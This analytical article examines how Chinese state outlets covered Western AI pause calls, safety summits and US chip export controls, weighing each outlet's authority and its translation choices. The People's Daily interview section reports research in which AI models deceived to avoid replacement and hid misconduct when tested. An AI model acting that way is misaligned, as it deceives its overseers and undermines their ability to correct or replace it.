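# How Chinese state media covered Western AI safety summits, pause calls and chip controls

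## The outlets, the events and the two kinds of coverage

Chinese state media are the news outlets that the Chinese Communist Party or the Chinese government owns or runs. Between 2023 and 2025 they covered three Western efforts to slow artificial intelligence (AI) down, make it safer or decide who gets it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Governments met at AI summits at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. The United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them (the chip controls).

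In some articles, writers in these outlets described AI as a real danger to every country, including China. In others, they described Western talk of safety or security as a way of keeping China out. How much either position reveals about the Chinese leadership's views depends on who publishes the outlet and what sort of article it is.

### Who owns the outlets and whom they write for

The four most important outlets here are People's Daily, Xinhua, Global Times and CGTN. The Communist Party ultimately controls all of them. In 2020 the American government classed their US operations as foreign missions. The US State Department's *Designation of Additional Chinese Media Entities as Foreign Missions* gives the reason that a foreign government owns or effectively controls them. The outlets differ in their audiences and in how closely they follow the leadership's wording.

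People's Daily belongs directly to the Central Committee, the body of senior officials that formally leads the party, and its president and editor-in-chief come from the party's central personnel system. State Media Monitor's profile *People's Daily*, part of a research project on government-run outlets, describes the paper as stating the party's position more than reporting on it. The print edition is in Chinese and is written for readers in China. The paper's website has English pages, but they also republish articles from Xinhua and Global Times, so an article there is not necessarily the paper's own.

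Xinhua, the state news agency, ranks as a ministry under the State Council, China's cabinet. It supplies more than 8,200 news organisations in 15 languages. The central government releases its announcements through Xinhua, and if another outlet's wording differs, Xinhua's prevails. Xinhua's standing rests on this formal role, which State Media Monitor's profile *Xinhua* traces to rules from 1950. In its 2026 budget, the agency told staff that they are party people before they are Xinhua people.

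Global Times is a nationalist tabloid that belongs to People's Daily but has to support itself financially. Its English edition first appeared on 20 April 2009, as Bodeen (2009) reported for the Associated Press. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese commentary, labels the Chinese edition hawkish and ranks it below People's Daily in authority. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”* says the propaganda system uses Global Times to send deliberately vague signals, and that readers' uncertainty about the paper's authority is part of the design. The two accounts are compatible, because a paper that doesn't commit anyone to what it publishes is convenient for trying out a line.

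CGTN is the foreign-language television network, and its website runs both news and opinion pieces by outside contributors. Its parent is China Media Group, which the government formed in March 2018 by merging the national television and radio broadcasters. The party's Central Publicity Department leads the group, and the group's president is also a deputy head of that department, according to State Media Monitor's profile *China Media Group*. This arrangement led to CGTN losing its British licence in February 2021, when the regulator Ofcom (2021) concluded that the company holding the licence lacked the editorial control over programmes that British law requires.

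Two other state-run papers supply supporting evidence. China Daily publishes in English for foreign readers, and Science and Technology Daily is the newspaper of China's science ministry.

### Editorials, commentaries, wire reports and quoted experts

An article's weight depends only partly on the outlet that publishes it. The usual scale for judging that weight comes from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, and Michael Swaine, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) turned the scale into a quick guide for readers of Chinese news.

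An unsigned editorial in People's Daily ranks near the top in authority because the paper represents the Central Committee, while one in Global Times carries far less weight. Miller, quoted by Swaine, says that nothing in Global Times is "authoritative" in any meaningful sense. Western newsrooms have often missed this difference. The Guardian, for example, once used a Global Times editorial as the source for a headline saying that "state media" had urged China to plan to take Taiwan by force. But the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that fast, unauthoritative commentary still indicates domestic pressure that the government faces and allows, and marks the bounds of acceptable debate.

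Signed commentaries fall into types according to the name on them. People's Daily publishes pieces on foreign affairs under the name Zhong Sheng (钟声), a pseudonym that sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre". Swaine first classed these as quasi-authoritative, but later as, at best, a prominent type of non-authoritative comment. Since even a specialist of his standing changed his mind, readers should be slow to treat any one such piece as policy. Journalists still do so. In *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, for example, Tian (2026) presented a People's Daily commentary as one of Beijing's clearest statements on AI and relations with Washington.

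A commentary by a named professor carries even less weight. Miller writes in *Valedictory* that since the 1990s Chinese outlets have routinely published foreign-policy specialists who contradict one another. She leaves open whether such a piece has any political meaning before a leader takes up the idea.

Wire reports are a different kind of evidence. When Xinhua transmits an official text, readers can treat the wording as the government's own. When it reports a foreign event, its attitude shows mostly in which speakers and criticisms it includes. Identical coverage across outlets can also be informative, since it may reflect official orders. A leaked instruction from January 2017 reportedly told outlets to use only Xinhua copy for news about China–US relations, though such leaks are hard to authenticate.

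An expert quoted in a news story does not speak for officials, but an editor chose the quotation. The 2025 Zhong Sheng articles on trade used the same technique at a higher level. The Lowy Institute in Sydney observed that they cited American voices and institutions to argue that American tariffs would hurt America. A quotation from a foreign critic in a Chinese news story is therefore good evidence of the argument the editors wanted to print, but not of what officials believe.

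### Why the English and the Chinese may differ

Chinese editors and officials write for two audiences, and the texts do not always match. In *What's Lost in Translation?*, Mokry compared passages from 91 Chinese speeches and foreign-policy documents from 2013 to 2019 with the official English versions. More than half contained differences. In 70 per cent of the substantive differences, the Chinese text signalled more ambition at odds with existing international rules than the English did. For instance, the Chinese version of the report to the party's 2017 congress describes the government as speeding up the transformation of global governance, while the English version says only that it has encouraged an "evolution".

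The evidence for newspapers is thinner than for those government documents. Asia Times looked at two Global Times pieces about Donald Trump during his first term. The editors had translated their own editorial into English almost word for word. They cut several paragraphs from a professor's commentary and replaced its headline, which warned that Trump might get tougher on China, with a neutral question about Asia-Pacific policy. But when the English edition was new, a writer for Time noticed that it also ran stories on subjects that were taboo in Chinese. English articles are therefore evidence of what the outlets tell foreigners, and the Chinese text is needed to establish what Chinese readers saw.

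### The events in order

- 7 October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- 17 October 2023: the Commerce Department widens the chip controls to cover slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China.
- 18 October 2023: Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing.
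- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where China signs the declaration.
- 21–22 May 2024: South Korea and Britain host the AI Seoul Summit.
- 2 December 2024: the Commerce Department adds high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and blacklists 140 more organisations.
- 13 January 2025: the Biden administration announces limits on AI chip sales to most of the world; the Trump administration drops them in May.
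- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- April 2025: the Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip built to comply with the earlier limits, then allows sales again that summer.

Global Times follows the same chronology for chips in *GT investigates*, which traces the "chip war" from the controls of October 2022 to the wider ones a year later.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

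Xi's announcement came one day after the second round of chip controls and two weeks before Bletchley. The government must have drafted the text earlier, so the timing does not show that it was a reply. But it gave Chinese officials and journalists a common vocabulary for both subjects when they needed one. Within days, China's ambassador sent the text to the UN Secretary-General, attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

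The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a preamble and eleven proposals. In the preamble, the government calls AI governance a task common to all countries and speaks of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". To address these, it proposes that countries work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, act prudently with military AI, and set up testing based on levels of risk. It wants developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The government also supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

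Another proposal is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. The government opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The proposal names no country, but after the chip controls most readers would have understood it to mean the United States.

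Both sets of clauses return in later coverage, sometimes nearly verbatim. Global Times' *Do not interpret China's participation in global AI safety summit narrowly* (2023), for example, repeats the clause on exclusive groups. Such repetition is normal and gives little evidence of what a writer privately believes. Miller recalls that for some sixteen years Chinese media listed the "four modernizations" (agriculture, industry, national defence, and science and technology) in one fixed order, then suddenly changed it in February 1981. A journalist who reproduces a clause of the Initiative is following the official line, so a choice to go beyond the clause or leave half of it out is worth noticing.

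### Three questions to put to an article

Shared-concern coverage presents the danger from AI as real and a problem for all countries, including China. Gatekeeping coverage presents Western safety or security measures as ways to exclude China or hold it back. Three questions help to tell them apart.

1. Whom or what does the writer name as the source of danger? In shared-concern coverage it is the technology, its misuse, or careless developers anywhere. In gatekeeping coverage it is a government, usually the American one, or a bloc.
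2. Does the writer call the stated safety or security reason a pretext? A writer who does is accusing someone of bad faith, which is more than disagreeing about policy.
3. What remedy does the writer ask for? Testing, regulation and joint rules suggest shared concern. An end to restrictions, or a seat at the table, suggests gatekeeping.

The answers need not agree. In the Initiative's clause on exclusive groups, the danger is other states' conduct and the remedy is to stop it, but the government nowhere claims that anyone's safety worries are fake. An article that only quotes the clause is a mild case of gatekeeping, which becomes a strong one if the author adds that "safety" is a cover story. Calls for a UN body are ambiguous in another way, since they can express worry about AI, a wish to dilute American influence, or both. Stock phrases are only hints, because a writer can use them in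 an article that is mainly about the dangers of AI. Examples are "small circle", which Chinese officials use for a closed group of US allies, and "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's name for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, which Chinese journalists like to quote.

### Anquan, safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) complicates the pretext question because it means both safety, in the sense of systems doing no harm, and security, in the sense of protection against adversaries. It appears in the Chinese terms for "AI safety summit" and "national security" (guojia anquan). Translators into English either choose one meaning or give both. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, uses "safety/security" several times.

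The word also covers more than either English term usually does. According to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), leading Chinese scientists discuss systems that might copy or modify themselves, or harm people to survive. The same study found that Chinese discussion of AI risk also includes text that might "incite the subversion of state power". An October 2023 draft standard on generative AI security lists 31 risks, and Concordia AI notes that they concern matters such as forbidden content, discrimination and privacy rather than the hazards of the most advanced models. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, places "AI security" inside Xi's "comprehensive national security concept", under which almost anything that might threaten the political system becomes a security matter. A Chinese official who calls for AI anquan may therefore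 be worried about AI that escapes human control, a foreign adversary or a chatbot that criticises the party.

This matters most for accusations of bad faith. American officials defend the chip controls by pointing to what China's armed forces might do with the chips. A Chinese writer who calls that "national security" argument a pretext is disputing Washington's motives for a trade restriction, and may still believe that advanced AI could escape human control. A writer who calls AI safety itself a pretext is making the broader accusation that warnings about dangerous systems, such as those in the pause letter, are meant to hold competitors back. Counting the two accusations together would make Chinese coverage look far more dismissive of AI risk than it may be. A reader can tell them apart by asking who is supposed to be in danger, and from what.

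### Limits of the evidence

Scholars have measured parts of this field. *Changes in Government Attention to AI Topics* (Zhu and Zhong, 2024) uses articles about AI on People's Daily Online to study how the government's attention to AI changed. *Buzz Across Borders* covers 30,061 Chinese news items about ChatGPT and links their volume to the volume of discussion abroad, so some apparent Chinese editorial decisions may instead reflect world news. *Xi–Biden Summit coverage* (Zhang and Shaw) compares how People's Daily and China Daily covered a single diplomatic meeting in November 2023.

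None of these is a content analysis of how state media covered the pause letter, the AI summits or the chip controls, and there seems to be no other study that is. Any description of that coverage therefore has to rely on individual articles. These can show how an outlet treated a subject on a given date and in a given kind of article. They cannot show how often it did so, or that it never took some line, since a missing article may be hard to find or no longer online. English articles are also easier for outsiders to find than Chinese ones, so any such sample will over-represent what the outlets wrote for foreigners.

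Alongside its public media, China has long had restricted publications for officials. Miller argues that competing views circulate in them before a decision, and that the public press explains the official line afterwards. An analyst can infer the purposes behind public articles, as Miller did for much of her career. It is harder to infer whether the leaders privately fear advanced AI, because they could approve the same article out of fear or merely because they found the language of shared danger useful.

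## Danger as a shared concern: the calls for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) warns of "profound risks to society and humanity" from systems that compete with human intelligence, and 27,565 people had signed it by 5 May 2023. Chinese journalists had little reason to suspect that a foreign government was behind the letter, because a private organisation published it and the companies it would have stopped first were American. Some writers in Chinese state media backed it that spring, and others reported the views of Chinese executives who rejected it, but nobody called it a Western plot in the articles that can still be found.

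### CGTN, China Daily and Science and Technology Daily on the letter

CGTN ran two stories that drew on Reuters. The earlier one, *Experts call to pause training AI models more powerful than GPT-4* (29 March 2023), relays the letter's warning and names prominent signatories, such as Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

CGTN's follow-up of 2 April, *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023), is about the letter's Western critics. Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, objected that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and that ignoring present harms was a privilege. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut argued that AI can worsen threats such as nuclear war long before it reaches human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, mentioned people who think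 Musk wants to slow down competing companies, and laughed the idea off. CGTN could have used that remark to present the letter as a way of holding China back, but it added no comment, and the text of neither story mentions China.

This is weak evidence of CGTN's own attitude, because much of the wording is borrowed from Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which opens almost identically. Reuters later corrected its story to say that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, not the primary one, but CGTN's copy still has the original claim.

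*Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), an unsigned opinion piece published by China Daily on 3 April, endorses the letter outright: "It is time that a suspension button is pressed for giant AI systems." It presents the technology itself as the danger and the pause as the remedy, and it questions nobody's motives, which makes it a very clear example of shared-concern coverage. It also says the signatories want a "security agreement", where the letter refers to safety protocols. This looks like a translation back into English of *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. But according to the photo caption, leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause, and the piece neither answers them nor mentions what Chinese laboratories ought to do.

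Science and Technology Daily followed with a signed opinion piece in English on 13 April. In *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, Gong (2023) concedes that critics find the letter too concerned with hypothetical risks and that it may change nothing. OpenAI had said that developers might "at some point" have to limit the growth of the computing power they use, and Gong replies that the point is now. Gong concludes that the letter "isn't perfect" but its spirit is correct, and that governments need to pass laws on AI before it is too late. Gong cites only Western authorities, including the European police agency Europol and Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who signed the letter.

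These pieces are all in English, but at least one newspaper covered the letter sympathetically in Chinese. Shen (2023) interviewed Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed the letter, for the Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao. Zeng said that large models were developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He thought a six-month pause was necessary but too short to prepare properly. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes several signatories from the mainland and Hong Kong, one of whom disagreed with parts of the letter but hoped for better coordination among the big companies.

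### The executives' case for catching up

China Daily reported that Chinese executives answered the letter on 30 March, some of them at the Boao Forum, a yearly conference of business and political leaders. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the technology company iFlytek, said that nobody can stop or reverse a technology once it has advanced, though she also wanted AI to be safe and controllable. Shen Dou of Baidu, which had recently launched the chatbot Ernie Bot, urged Chinese companies to act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much.

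Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, made the fullest argument in a post on the social media platform Weibo. Zhou wrote that large language models would bring a new industrial revolution and raise productivity, making the countries that had them more competitive. Chinese companies were still about two years behind GPT-4, so Zhou thought it was too early to worry about the risks and that China should build its own models. The greatest danger, in Zhou's view, was failing to develop them. Liu (2023) translates that danger as the "biggest risk to security" in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, also for China Daily, while the other report has "the greatest insecurity". Zhou presumably meant anquan in the sense of national strength, while the signatories were worried about it in the sense of safety.

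This is an argument for catching up. No executive in either China Daily report calls the letter an attempt to contain China. That accusation would have been awkward, because a halt to training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI and left companies two years behind it free to catch up.

The argument has weaknesses. If the most advanced models are the dangerous ones, being behind means only that Chinese companies won't cause the first accident, and it doesn't protect China from an American one. All three companies also had a commercial interest in AI. The two-year gap soon became doubtful too. In October 2023 Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that the company's newest model was in no way inferior to GPT-4, according to *ChatGPT打响大模型热潮第一枪!人工智能大模型火爆全年的背后* (Zhao and Liu, 2023), a Global Times review of the year in AI. If Li was right, then by Zhou's reasoning it was no longer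 too early to worry.

Respondents were split on a pause in *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), an online survey of 566 people in China by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. About 33 per cent supported some form of six-month pause, 31 per cent opposed one and 30 per cent thought it would not work, but 91 per cent wanted mandatory ethics and safety rules for large models used in public-facing services.

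### Global Times, People's Daily and Xinhua

Searches in Chinese and English found no Global Times, People's Daily or Xinhua article about the 2023 letter, but the three outlets may still have covered it.

Global Times did cover related subjects. In *China launches draft regulation for AI-generated content to nurture industry*, published on 12 April 2023, Shen and Xiong (2023) presented China's draft rules for generative AI as a boost for the industry at a time of "rising global concerns". The experts they quoted were worried about data leaks, monopolies and ethics. They also reported that the Biden administration was considering checks on AI tools, and treated this as the same kind of step China was taking.

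The year-end review by Zhao and Liu is more striking because it is in Chinese and appeared in a newspaper known for nationalism. They quote the May 2023 statement in which AI experts compared the risk of human extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and they write that the whole world must work together on the problems AI brings. They name Musk as the leading figure behind the statement, but he was not among its signatories when it came out. They may have confused it with the pause letter, which he had signed.

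### The superintelligence statement in People's Daily

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued another appeal, this one to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every respect. More than 800 people signed at first, among them Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) noted that AI companies had largely ignored the earlier letter.

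People's Daily took up the new statement on 9 January 2026 in a conversation between Peng Fei, one of its commentators, and Zeng Yi. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026) goes well beyond the usual official phrases. Zeng says that the central risks are loss of control and failed alignment, in which a system's goals diverge from human values. Zeng cites research in which current models used deception to avoid being replaced and hid misconduct when they recognised a test. Zeng argues that the usual method of training models on human feedback will probably fail with superintelligence, and that it is better to slow down a little than to risk a disaster that humanity cannot undo.

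Peng does criticise the West as reckless, saying that some developed countries have the accelerator pressed to the floor. But a writer who believed that Western safety talk was a device for holding China back would be unlikely to ask the West for more of it.

Five weeks later, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts in English under the heading "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views are not necessarily the newspaper's. The editors cut the examples of deceptive models and Peng's questions, including the remark about the accelerator. In the Chinese text, Zeng says that "developed countries" with advanced technology have a special duty to prevent reckless development, and China says it is not a developed country. The English version has only "countries with advanced AI technologies", which would include China.

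One interview with a scientist in People's Daily is not party policy, even if the interviewer is on the newspaper's staff. Much of the Chinese support for a pause also comes from one well-connected scientist, Zeng, who signed the 2023 letter, explained it to Wenhui Bao, was the first-named author of the survey and gave the People's Daily interview. Zeng also directed the institute behind the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), which assured readers that the letter was not meant to impede AI. Editors were willing to print Zeng's views, but the repeated appearances don't show wider support.

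In June 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic asked the major laboratories to slow or pause work on their most advanced models, because AI might be designing its own successors within two years. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, points to reports that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing only days before. Fudan is not a news outlet, but its scholars' doubt, like the one about Musk in 2023, concerns a company's motives rather than a country's.

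### Do the warnings express official fear?

The strongest warning in an official publication appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warns that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival, and adds that no single country can manage such risks alone.

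The warning is one sentence long and follows passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version of the essay's opening part, repeated it word for word on the journal's website eleven days later, so its inclusion was deliberate.

Qing Yuan also attacks unnamed countries for export controls and "small circles", and blames them for obstructing cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. This combines the two kinds of coverage into a single argument that the danger is real and American policy keeps countries from dealing with it together. A companion piece, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), proposes remedies that are milder than the warning. It calls for red lines, early-warning systems and AI that stays under human control, but not for a slowdown. For international cooperation, it recommends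 starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay came out three days before Xi met Trump, who said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The timing is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose, because Qiushi appears on the 1st and 16th of every month.

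Other evidence suggests that official concern has grown. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the China AI Safety and Development Association. A group of Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese texts, they found that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely, and that experts who seem sincerely worried had gained a platform. But they think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions.

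Xi spoke of "loss of control" (失控) over AI in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. But she doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's top theory journal used "human control" broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Western debate instead stresses the threat of superintelligence to human existence.

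Arcesati's caution was reasonable in July, and it still applies to any official who says only that AI must stay "controllable". It fits the November essay less well, because Qing Yuan names goals that diverge from human intentions, an intelligence explosion and a threat to survival, which are the same dangers that Western researchers worry about.

In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives an explanation similar to Zhou's 2023 argument. While Chinese models lagged, Lu writes, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the best American ones, Beijing talks about safety more, partly because it needs credibility abroad. Lu leaves open whether action will follow, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on the developers of such models.

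Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the government to demand more testing before companies release their models. Such a demand would be better evidence than an essay because the testing would take Chinese companies time and money, but its value as evidence would depend largely on what the tests were for. Singer and colleagues found that Chinese institutions already test whether models help with making dangerous chemicals and whether they give answers that harm the country's image.

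## Safety and security as gatekeeping: the US chip controls

In coverage of the chip controls, Chinese writers presented Washington, rather than the technology, as the danger. Their case against what the Biden administration called a "small yard, high fence" hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. They argued that Washington stretches "national security" to cover ordinary commerce, wants to preserve an American lead, coerces third countries, and hurts its own companies while pushing China to make its own chips.

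### The case against the controls

China's official complaint is that Washington abuses the concept of national security. On 18 October 2023, the day after the US widened the controls, Global Times' *China hits back at intensified US chip export controls* (2023) relayed a Commerce Ministry statement making this charge. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025) reported that the ministry repeated it in January 2025 against the AI Diffusion Rule, which set new limits on chip sales to most of the world.

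People's Daily published blunter versions. *US "small yard, high fence" strategy will eventually backfire* (Zhong Sheng, 2024), its foreign-affairs column of 12 January 2024, attacked an American investigation into older, widely used chips made in China. It said the US "disguises" its strategy as protecting national security, which makes it strong gatekeeping coverage. A commentary of 16 June 2025 on People's Daily Online (2025) warned against using national security as a "catch-all excuse". Song (2023) made a similar argument in Global Times' Chinese edition, in *Is the US Likely To Revise Its Chip Blockade on China?*, and blamed "strategic anxiety" for an excessive policy.

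The Global Times editorial *'High fence, small yard' approach forces the world to 'de-Americanize'* (19 July 2024) claimed that Washington's real motive was to curb China's momentum in high technology and keep its own leading position. An earlier China Daily editorial, *Chip export controls 'national security' showboating* (12 December 2023), supported the same point by citing Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, as saying that the goal was to slow China down and that AI chips mostly have commercial uses.

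The July 2024 editorial responded to reports that Washington might press Japanese and Dutch companies to sell less to China. The Diffusion Rule gave more grounds for this complaint, because it exempted about 18 allies, capped sales to some 120 other countries and shut out China and Russia. In Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua called the arrangement a "small circle" for containing China.

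When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it also said that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. An expert cited in Global Times' *US claim of using Huawei AI chips 'anywhere' breaks its export controls* (2025), published on 14 May, called this long-arm jurisdiction, the use of American law to govern conduct abroad. On the same day, China Daily's editorial *US should cease measures aimed at curbing China's high-tech progress* (2025) described the US statement as coercing other economies into avoiding Huawei.

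Editors relied on American sources for the harm to American companies. Global Times' October 2023 report cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a complete ban on sales to China could cost US chip companies 37 per cent of their revenue. Global Times and China Daily both quoted Bill Gates, who told CNN in May 2025 that the bans had forced the Chinese to go "full speed ahead" in chip manufacturing. CGTN's *AI Chip Restrictions* (2025), a television report of 19 January on the Diffusion Rule, also relied on interviewees, one of whom thought that Chinese start-ups had learned from sanctions to manage with fewer chips. The CGTN report is much milder than the People's Daily column because nobody in it calls the American security argument false.

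### Washington's reasons and the evidence

In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the chip controls by pointing to China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of putting civilian technology to military use. It argued that advanced AI can speed up military decisions, improve planning and logistics, and help with electronic warfare and signals intelligence. It also mentioned facial-recognition surveillance and human rights abuses.

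These reasons answer part of the first Chinese complaint. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, so the military worry can be sincere even if most buyers are commercial. But the range of restricted technology did grow. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy, argues that Washington came to treat whole supply chains as matters of national security. Even the first rules, in October 2022, set the threshold for "advanced" logic chips at a manufacturing generation that industry leaders had already surpassed.

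Defenders of the controls largely concede that the aim is to stay ahead. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, one of the strongest arguments for the controls, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that the goal of the 2022 restrictions is to "maximize the United States' AI advantage over China". Triolo cites a former senior Commerce Department official, Kevin Wolf, who denies that the controls were meant to preserve technological dominance. The Chinese writers need more than the aim of staying ahead to prove that security is a pretext, because keeping a lead in advanced AI is a security policy if the technology will shape the military balance.

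Better evidence that security was a pretext came from the Trump administration's dealings. *Beware of the US "chip card"* (Meng, Xu-Pan and Wang, 2025), published in China Daily on 18 July 2025, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called the controls on Nvidia a "negotiating chip" in trade talks. Then in January 2026 the Commerce Department allowed sales of the much more powerful H200, while acknowledging serious risks to national security in the same regulation. McGuire called this incoherent. Such bargaining raises doubts about how much the Trump administration believed in the controls as a security measure, but it is little evidence about the sincerity of the Biden administration, which wrote most of the rules.

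The complaint about third countries accurately describes the controls' reach. The research firm Rhodium Group wrote that with the October 2023 rules the US was asserting itself as the "de facto regulator" of the world's chip industry. Washington retreated on the Ascend guidance within days, when the Commerce Department replaced the sentence about "anywhere in the world" with a warning about the risks of using such chips, as China Daily's *Latest achievements of Chinese companies show US' tech curbs a futile proposition* (2025) noted. It is harder to say whether pressure on allies amounts to coercion, since some of them may share the American worry.

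The claim that American companies lose money also has good support. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports substantial lost revenue for chip and equipment makers in the US and allied countries. Experts disagree about Chinese self-reliance. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the same argument as the Chinese outlets, that scarcity will push China to build up its own industry, and Triolo thinks it already has.

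McGuire disagrees, noting that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and that the two sides' published plans implied a gap of seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Even on very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could make, McGuire expected its total output of computing power to fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. The 2027 figures are projections, but they show a weakness in the Chinese argument, because China can invest more in chips in response to the controls and still fall further behind.

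### Harmful or futile?

State outlets say that the controls do grave damage and also that they don't work, sometimes in the same article. *China lambasts Biden administration's new AI rules* (Wang and Zhang, 2025) appeared in Global Times on 14 January 2025. It quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who said the real purpose of the Diffusion Rule was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to progress. It also quotes Hu Ming, a manager at a Chinese data company, who calls the rule a "futile attempt" but concedes that it may slow Chinese AI for a while.

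Hu's position is consistent if the controls delay China by a few years but America loses its Chinese market for good. Other writers also describe early pain followed by recovery. In late 2024 Huanqiu, Global Times' Chinese-language website, carried a piece by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The piece recalled that many people in the industry had felt great pressure in 2020, and argued that each new round of sanctions now achieved less. As proof, it cited a 21.4 per cent rise in China's semiconductor exports in the first ten months of the year. But that figure covers all chips, not just the most advanced ones, which the controls target.

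Beijing keeps demanding that the restrictions be removed, which suggests that officials think they hurt China, even though the newspapers call them futile. If the restrictions mainly strengthened China, Beijing would have little reason to make this demand. Global Times has lately come closer to admitting the harm. On 30 November 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reported Chinese analysts' view that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing power.

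### National security, not AI safety

These writers accuse Washington of inventing or exaggerating a threat from China, but none of them calls AI safety a pretext. They respond to the alleged threat with arguments about trade, supply chains and the right to develop.

When the writers mention safety, they support it. China Daily, after many paragraphs on containment in its editorial of 14 May 2025, asks the US to work with China to ensure that AI development is "safe and a boon for the world". In Xinhua's *China says to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* (2025), Guo objects that the Diffusion Rule goes against countries' common interest in developing AI responsibly. These remarks are only a sentence each and easy to make, but they present AI safety as something that China supports and American policy obstructs.

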